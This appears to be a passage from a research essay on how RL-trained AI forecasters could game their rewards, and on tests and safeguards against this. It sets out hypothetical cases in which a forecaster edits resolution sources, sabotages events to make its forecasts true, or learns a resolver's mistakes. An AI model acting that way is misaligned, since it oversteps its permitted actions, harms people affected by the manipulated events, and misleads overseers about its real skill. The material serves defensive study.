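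The first attempt's advantage came from its forecast. It would have scored the same as the others if it had changed the source but still reported 0.5. If another attempt had also reported 0.95, without changing the source, both would have received +0.12. Within a single group, the training signal is therefore the same for an attempt that changed the verdict and one that made a lucky guess.

Over many questions, training can distinguish forecasters that act on a source from those that only report a high probability. An attempt that raises the chance of an event to 0.95 and reports 0.95 gets an average advantage of +0.15, while an attempt that reports 0.95 when nobody has acted gets −0.15. But training needs enough examples of acting to learn the difference. FutureWorld's eight days of training would have provided about 10,300 attempts on usable questions. If one attempt in a thousand tried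 to change a source, there would be only about ten examples, and many of these might fail. In experiments with answer judges, Lyu and colleagues similarly found that models did not learn tricks when their exposure to them was below a certain level.

The signal also fades as acting becomes common, because the other attempts can start to expect it. If the others all report f, and the acting attempt moves the chance to q′ and reports q′, its expected advantage is

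¾(q′ − f)².

With f = 0.5 and q′ = 0.95, this gives the +0.15 above. Now suppose every attempt has a 50% chance of acting and one action is enough. The policy learns in training that if one attempt does not act, another probably will, so the best report for an attempt that does not act is about 0.89. The average advantage of an attempt that acts is only about 0.001, because all four attempts benefit from a more predictable verdict and GRPO subtracts the benefits they share.

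Hudson deliberately uses a similar principle in *Joint Scoring Rules*, where several agents predict the consequences of a decision and compete for a fixed total reward. This removes their incentive to steer the decision-maker towards more predictable options. GRPO's advantages also add up to zero within a group, but this protects against influence only to the extent that the other attempts account for it.

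Under the formula, GRPO can also make the signal stronger. Suppose a product release has a 90% chance of happening, and three attempts report 0.9. A fourth attempt sabotages the release, which lowers the chance to 5%, and reports 0.05. Its expected loss falls only from 0.09 to 0.0475, but its expected advantage is 0.54 because the other three forecasts are now badly wrong. Training on group comparisons therefore gives the largest advantage to actions that the other attempts' forecasts don't account for.

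Other design choices can strengthen the signal too:

- **One attempt per question.** If the algorithm compares the reward with a learned estimate, as PPO does, the other attempts do not cancel the gain. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.95 is then worth the full 0.2025.
- **Several questions per attempt.** If one page settles 20 of the questions that an attempt answers, and the pipeline adds up the rewards, one edit could bring 20 times the gain.
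- **Division by the standard deviation.** In a group of four, an attempt that scores better than three identical ones gets an advantage of 1.73 after the division, however small the difference. The signal then fades much less as the forecasts move closer together.

The forecaster may also have learned to look for such opportunities before forecasting training begins. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation tried to find out how it was scored. A forecaster with this habit would alter resolution sources more often than one that discovers the idea by chance, and would be more likely to adjust its forecast afterwards.

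### Protecting the source

Frozen archives and fixed verdicts provide the strongest protection, because they leave nothing for the forecaster to change. The archive has to cover the verdict as well as the forecaster's evidence. If a pipeline gives the model dated articles but checks a live web page after the forecast, the model could still change that page. Live training can't use this protection, because the verdict does not exist yet.

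For live training, withholding write access is the most practical measure, since the forecaster rarely needs to post, edit or send anything to make a prediction. But a tool meant only for reading can sometimes make changes, because opening certain web addresses submits a form or triggers an action. A search interface such as FutureWorld's carries less of this risk than a browser. If the forecaster needs to read full pages, a separate program can fetch copies for it and block requests that could change anything.

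Checking several sources makes a false record harder to create if the sources are independent. One of the bettors pressing Fabian pointed out that the *Economic Times*, an Indian news site, was already quoting the Beit Shemesh report. A resolver that found both would have had two articles based on one reporter's account. For temperatures, a second weather station nearby would be a better check than a second website that republishes the same reading. If the sources conflict, the pipeline can delay the verdict, but discarding the question would risk the selection bias described earlier.

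Adding sources does not help when the forecaster has changed the event itself, because all of them will correctly report the change. It also does not help when the question defines its answer by a particular source. Under the literal rules of the Myrnohrad market, the map's shading decided the result, so other evidence about the front line would not have corrected it.

Better resolution criteria can make brief changes to a source less effective. Polymarket has begun to settle markets on seven cryptocurrencies using a price averaged over time, to limit manipulation (Carter, 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*). If a trader pushes a price up by 3% for one minute of a half-hour window, the average moves by only 0.1%. Since the unauthorised edit, the Institute for the Study of War has marked its map as provisional until staff finish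 working on it, and then as final. A resolver that waits for the final version would ignore an edit that staff remove before then.

Withholding forecasts until their questions are settled prevents them from influencing readers or appearing in the resolver's search results. This has little downside in training, where nobody needs the forecasts immediately. It is less effective if deployed copies of the same model are already answering the public's questions about the same events. For example, thousands of forecasts of a bank run from those copies might influence depositors even if the similar training forecast is hidden.

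A service that sells forecasts cannot withhold them all. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to publish most forecasts and still train on the results. After its "counterfactual oracle", an AI that only answers questions, gives an answer, a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people see the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the system hides the answer, waits for the event and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Because the oracle earns rewards only when nobody has read its answer, it cannot gain by influencing readers.

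Rewarding the oracle only for unpublished forecasts reduces the training data. If FutureWorld published 90% of its forecasts, only about 32 of its roughly 320 usable questions a day would provide a reward. The oracle also learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which may differ from what happens when people see it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the second drawback by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company might, for example, earn 6 if the forecast stayed hidden. If investors saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict 6, which was correct for hidden forecasts, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication. The training removed the incentive to steer investors but left the network's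 published forecasts inaccurate.

The method addresses only influence through the forecast. If an agent edits a web page during its research, the edit can change the verdict even if nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle can act only through its answers and that nobody can manipulate the automated system that checks them. A live pipeline would therefore still need to restrict the forecaster's tools and protect the resolution sources.

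The pipeline must also hide every forecast that could substitute for the hidden one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. With GRPO, this means hiding all four attempts at a question and preventing deployed copies of the model from answering it until the event is settled.

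## How to tell better forecasting from better gaming

A forecaster whose Brier score improves on unseen questions from the pipeline that trained it may have become better at predicting events. It may also have learned how the pipeline words its questions, which ones it discards and which mistakes its resolver makes. The improved score does not separate these explanations, because the same writer and resolver handled both the training questions and the unseen ones.

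Four kinds of test can help, but each is blind to some routes to gaming.

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score the forecaster on questions that other people wrote and settled | Clues and resolver habits specific to the pipeline | Habits that human and automated resolvers share |
| Settle a sample again by hand | Resolver errors that the forecaster has learned to predict; edited sources, if the checker uses others | Clues in the wording, biased discarding, events the forecaster has changed |
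| Remove the evidence | Clues in the question text | Clues in the evidence, such as thin news coverage |
| Change the resolver, or plant a bias in it | Whether training makes forecasts follow the resolver | Errors that both resolvers share |

### Questions that other people wrote and settled

Foresight Learning provides the best evidence of this kind. Turtel and colleagues found that training improved the forecaster's Brier score by 0.045 on the pipeline's own questions and by 0.068 (from 0.247 to 0.179) on the 293 Metaculus questions.

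The gain on questions that people wrote counts against gaming of the generator as the main cause of the improvement, because a habit tied to the generator's wording would not have helped there. The difference between the two gains may be chance. If we guess that the change in score on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, each gain is more than five standard errors from zero, but the difference between them is only about one and a half standard errors.

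The model may still have improved partly by learning to say No more often. If about 30% of the 293 questions resolved Yes, the rate Bosse and colleagues give for Metaculus, a forecaster that always answered 0.3 would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 without reading the questions. This would account for 0.037 of the 0.068 improvement.

Turtel and colleagues do not report the share of Yes answers among their 293 questions, and the comparison between their trained model and a constant forecast is sensitive to that share. If it was 23%, a constant forecast of 0.23 would match the model. On the pipeline's own questions, the two would match at a share of 27%, not far below the 29% in FutureSearch's set. The team has released its datasets and the trained model, so others could count the answers and make the comparison.

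The calibration figures suggest that much of the gain was of this simple kind. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean forecast and the share of Yes results when forecasts are grouped by probability. On the Metaculus questions, training reduced it from 0.2175 to 0.1042. An average gap of 0.2175 adds at least 0.2175² = 0.047 to the Brier score. Replacing the untrained model's forecasts with the frequencies observed in each group would therefore have achieved roughly 70% of the improvement, without making the model any better at telling which events would happen.

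Better calibration benefits users if such events are really that rare. To see whether a forecaster has learned anything more, Bosse and colleagues also compute refinement, the part of the Brier score that measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A constant forecast has a refinement of zero, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.085 on FutureSearch's questions. Comparing refinement before and after training would show how much of Foresight Learning's gain goes beyond a general shift towards No.

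Testing for transfer also misses gaming that relies on habits the two sets of resolvers share. If the people who settle Metaculus questions record No when they find no report, a forecaster that learned to expect this from Gemini 2.5 Flash would keep its advantage on Metaculus.

Lightning Rod, the company behind Foresight Learning, reports that a later model, Foresight v3, scores better on ForecastBench than the entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and slightly worse than Gemini. This is good evidence of forecasting ability because ForecastBench questions are about events whose outcomes are not yet known. However, the ranking does not show how much of that ability came from training on machine-written questions.

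The evidence for OpenForesight is more mixed. DeepSeek v3 wrote its training questions, while o4-mini-high wrote its test questions from news outlets outside the training set. The gain on the test questions is therefore unlikely to come from quirks of DeepSeek v3 or of a training outlet such as *Forbes*. But it could still come from patterns common to questions written backwards from an answer.

Chandak and colleagues report good results on outside questions. On 86 questions from FutureX, their model had by far the highest accuracy of those they compared and close to the best Brier score. It also improved on 449 Metaculus questions, beating DeepSeek-R1 but not GPT-OSS-120B. However, the training mix included 2,000 older Metaculus questions, so the Metaculus gain cannot count as transfer from machine-written questions alone. In a smaller experiment, training only on machine-written questions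 with free-text answers did not improve performance on Metaculus, possibly because naming a person is poor practice for judging a yes/no event.

Ye and colleagues repeated the recipe for comparison with AlphaBet. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 52,183 new questions generated in the style of OpenForesight and tested it on questions from March to May 2026. On Polymarket questions, its multi-answer Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, close to the 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability, though the confidence intervals overlap. On FutureX, the score improved from 0.612 to 0.583.

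A model can fail to transfer its training because the format or tools changed, as well as because of gaming, and such a change is the more likely reason for the poor Polymarket result. The model had trained on fixed passages, and in the test it searched less than the untrained model, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast against 12.4. It also named only one answer, so the scoring spread the remaining probability evenly over the others.

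Consistency checks avoid resolver errors because they don't require questions to be resolved. Chandak and colleagues asked their model about events up to 2028 and looked for contradictions between its probabilities. Contradictions fell by 15% on a measure of how much a bettor could earn from them, and by 4% on a statistical measure. (The main text gives 44% and 19%, but the detailed results give the smaller figures.) The model became much better at keeping the probability of "A and B" consistent with the probabilities of A and of B, but its consistency between questions and their negations became worse, by 46% and 37% on the two measures.

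A forecaster that had learned to lean towards No would fail in this way. It might give 30% to an event and 30% to its opposite, when the two should add up to 100%. This is only a possible explanation, because the published averages do not show whether the sums were too low or too high, but it would be easy to check. Consistency proves little about skill, since a model that always answers 50% passes the negation check perfectly.

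### Settling a sample again by hand

If the forecaster has learned the resolver's errors, its improvement should shrink when a person corrects the verdicts. Let f₀ be the forecast before training and f₁ the forecast after it. For one question, the improvement in Brier score against the verdict R exceeds the improvement against the outcome Y by

2(f₀ − f₁)(Y − R).

This is zero when the verdict is correct. When the resolver has missed an event and training has lowered the forecast, it is positive, so the verdict makes the improvement look too large.

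In the earlier example, 250 of 1,500 questions concern public registers, the resolver misses 75 new entries, and training moves the forecast on register questions from 0.40 to 0.10. Each missed entry contributes 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 to the difference, and missed entries make up 5% of all questions, so the average difference is 0.03. The forecaster's score improves by 0.015 measured against the verdicts but worsens by 0.015 measured against the outcomes.

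Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question, so it is easy to estimate how long such a check would take. The table is based on the assumption that 4% of the verdicts are wrong, as in their sample.

| Questions checked | Working time | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 hours | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 217 hours | 40 | 3.0% to 5.4% |

The auditor needs the average difference between the two improvements as well as the error rate, because the error rate alone does not reveal gaming. In the register example, 100 random checks would give an estimated difference of 0.03, plus or minus 0.026, which barely rules out zero. 1,000 checks would reduce the margin to 0.008 but take more than five weeks.

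Random sampling wastes most of this effort, because the formula gives zero wherever training left the forecast unchanged. An auditor can instead draw questions with a probability proportional to the size of the change and weight the results to compensate. If training had changed only the register forecasts, all 100 checks would fall on register questions, and the margin would be about 0.009. That is nearly as good as the margin from 1,000 random checks, and the work would take 22 hours. In practice, training changes most forecasts at least a little, so the saving would be smaller.

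The person checking the resolver's answer needs evidence that the resolver did not have. An expert who relies on the same search results will often repeat the resolver's mistake, and AI help makes this more likely.

Even a perfect check cannot reveal faults that leave the verdicts correct, such as giveaway wording or biased discarding.

### Taking the evidence away

A forecaster that does well when given only the question must be using the question's wording, a learned base rate or general knowledge. The small classifier that read no news showed that wording can be enough on some question sets. Comparing the trained and untrained models, each with and without evidence, can show what training has added.

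Ye and colleagues compared AlphaBet, which they had trained on Polymarket questions, with the version of the model from before that training. They saved the articles each version had found, then asked both to forecast from the same articles without tools. The trained version's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Without articles, it was still better by 0.035, more than half that margin.

The scores suggest an innocent reason for the improvement. Without evidence, the untrained model scored 0.801, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. The trained model scored 0.765, about level with equal probabilities. Training seems mainly to have made the model less confident when it lacked evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which had not trained in this pipeline, scored 0.725 from the questions alone. Its knowledge runs to mid-February 2026, shortly before the events in the test,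 so a better-than-chance score without evidence can reflect general knowledge.

Two models that had not received AlphaBet's rewards, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, forecast slightly better from the saved articles found by the trained model than from those found by the untrained model. The improvements were 0.011 and 0.012, respectively. The trained model had therefore learned to find news that helps other forecasters, which is hard to explain as a trick that works only for itself.

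For pipelines with machine-written questions, the comparison should cover both those questions and questions people wrote before the outcomes were known. If training improves forecasts made from the question text alone on the first set but not the second, the forecaster has probably learned patterns in the pipeline's wording. No one seems to have published this comparison for OpenForesight or Foresight Learning.

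*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* provides some evidence that a model trained on OpenForesight, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, uses what it reads. The model answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the news passages in its prompt mentioned the right answer, but only 26% to 33% when they did not. When the researchers added one made-up article, the model adopted its misleading evidence and openly cited it on 81% of questions. Being so easily misled is a separate problem, but a forecaster that relied only on the form of the question would not have reacted to the article.

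Removing evidence is a much better way to learn what a forecast depends on than reading the model's reasoning. The same researchers deleted articles one at a time and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, tracked changes in the forecast more closely than the text did, with a rank correlation of 0.57 against 0.22. Such probes might help find forecasts that rest on something the reasoning omits, though the researchers did not test them on gaming.

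Removing the evidence can also hide gaming. A forecaster might treat thin news coverage as a sign that the resolver will miss the event. Without the articles, it loses this clue and its advantage disappears, just as a skilled news reader's would.

A test that removes one thing has to keep everything else fixed. Xu and colleagues ask for tests that isolate one component at a time, because better retrieval or prompts can look like a better model. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions and replayed the results after the questions had resolved. Switching the search service alone changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, almost as much as Foresight Learning gained on its own questions.

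### Changing the resolver on purpose

The most direct experiment would add a known bias to a resolver's verdicts and measure whether the forecaster learns it. Researchers have done this with graders of arithmetic and of long written answers, but apparently not with resolvers. The experiment would be simple in an offline forecasting pipeline, where the operators only have to edit the stored verdicts.

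With the register questions, starting from correct verdicts, the experiment could use three copies of the same model:

- One copy trains on the correct verdicts.
- Another trains on a version in which 75 of the 100 Yes verdicts on register questions have become No.
- The last trains on a version with 75 wrong verdicts scattered at random over all 1,500 questions.

All three copies then forecast new register questions. The formula for the best report predicts an average of about 0.40 from the first copy, 0.10 from the second and 0.41 from the third. If the second copy averages 0.25, it has moved halfway from 0.40 to the forecast that the planted bias rewards. The third copy shows whether wrong verdicts in general, rather than their concentration on one topic, caused the shift.

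Forecasts also vary randomly between runs. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which planted news articles rather than verdicts, found that two runs of the same model on the same clean evidence differed by 0.06 on average. It measured this noise first, and also added neutral articles to see how much any extra text would move the forecast. An experiment with planted verdicts should also train each copy several times, because training runs vary too. OpenForesight's final run took about 1,000 H100 GPU-hours, so three runs of each copy at that scale would need about 9,000, compared with about 20,000 for the whole OpenForesight project.

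A positive result would show that if the resolver has a bias of this size, training passes it on to the model. Finding out whether the real resolver has such a bias requires checking its resolutions by hand.

Operators can also compare two resolvers without corrupting any data. They use each resolver to settle the same questions, train one forecaster on each set of verdicts, and score both forecasters against both resolvers on new questions. The table gives the expected Brier scores on register questions if resolver A misses three quarters of new entries, resolver B misses none, and each forecaster has fully adapted to its own resolver.

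| Forecaster | Scored by resolver A | Scored by resolver B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's verdicts, forecasts 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Trained on B's verdicts, forecasts 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

A better forecaster would win in both columns. Here each wins only with its own resolver, so at least one has learned something about its resolver rather than the registers. Someone has to look up a few entries in the registers to find out which. If A and B make the same mistakes, both forecasters learn them and the scores show no difference. OpenForesight implements half of this design, since it evaluates with a separate answer judge but trains only one forecaster.

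### Leaked answers as a rival explanation

A forecaster also scores well when its evidence contains the answer, and this can make the other tests misleading. Checking the verdicts by hand finds nothing wrong, because they are correct. Removing the evidence lowers the score, which can be mistaken for proof that the forecaster was reading the news carefully. Eternis-Forecaster's high accuracy on questions whose passages mention the answer is ambiguous in the same way, because a passage may list the eventual winner as a candidate or report the win.

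Search engines are a common source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to request only pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question and had a model rate them for information from after the question opened. At least one page gave strong evidence about the result for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched human annotators' ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

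The leaks had several causes:

- A missile database that first appeared in 2017 had gained entries up to 2023.
- An article from 2016 carried a sidebar with a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

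El Lahib and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of these pages for 93 yes/no questions. Its Brier score was 0.108 with the strongly leaking pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.244 with no pages. The team had chosen these questions because at least one page revealed the answer, so the 0.134 improvement over clean pages is not typical of all questions. But if it applied only to the 41% of questions with such a page, the average score would still improve by about 0.055, as much as the gains from training.

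Removing the leaking pages may not be enough, because search rankings can reflect what became important later even when the pages are old and their text is unchanged. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently.

Foresight Learning relies on publishers' timestamps, which can be wrong, but heavy leakage probably does not explain its results. The untrained model had the same date limits and scored 0.2472 on Metaculus, about the score for always answering 50%. If its input had often contained the answers, it should have done much better. The trained model could still have learned to use a subtler leak that the untrained model did not.

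Copies of pages stored before the events reduce the problem. FutureSearch has released 1,417 of its questions with enough research to forecast them without the web. Questions that are still open give the strongest protection, because no page can yet contain the result. An operator could save the untrained and trained models' forecasts on a few hundred open questions, wait for the events, and have people resolve the questions on which the two models disagree most.
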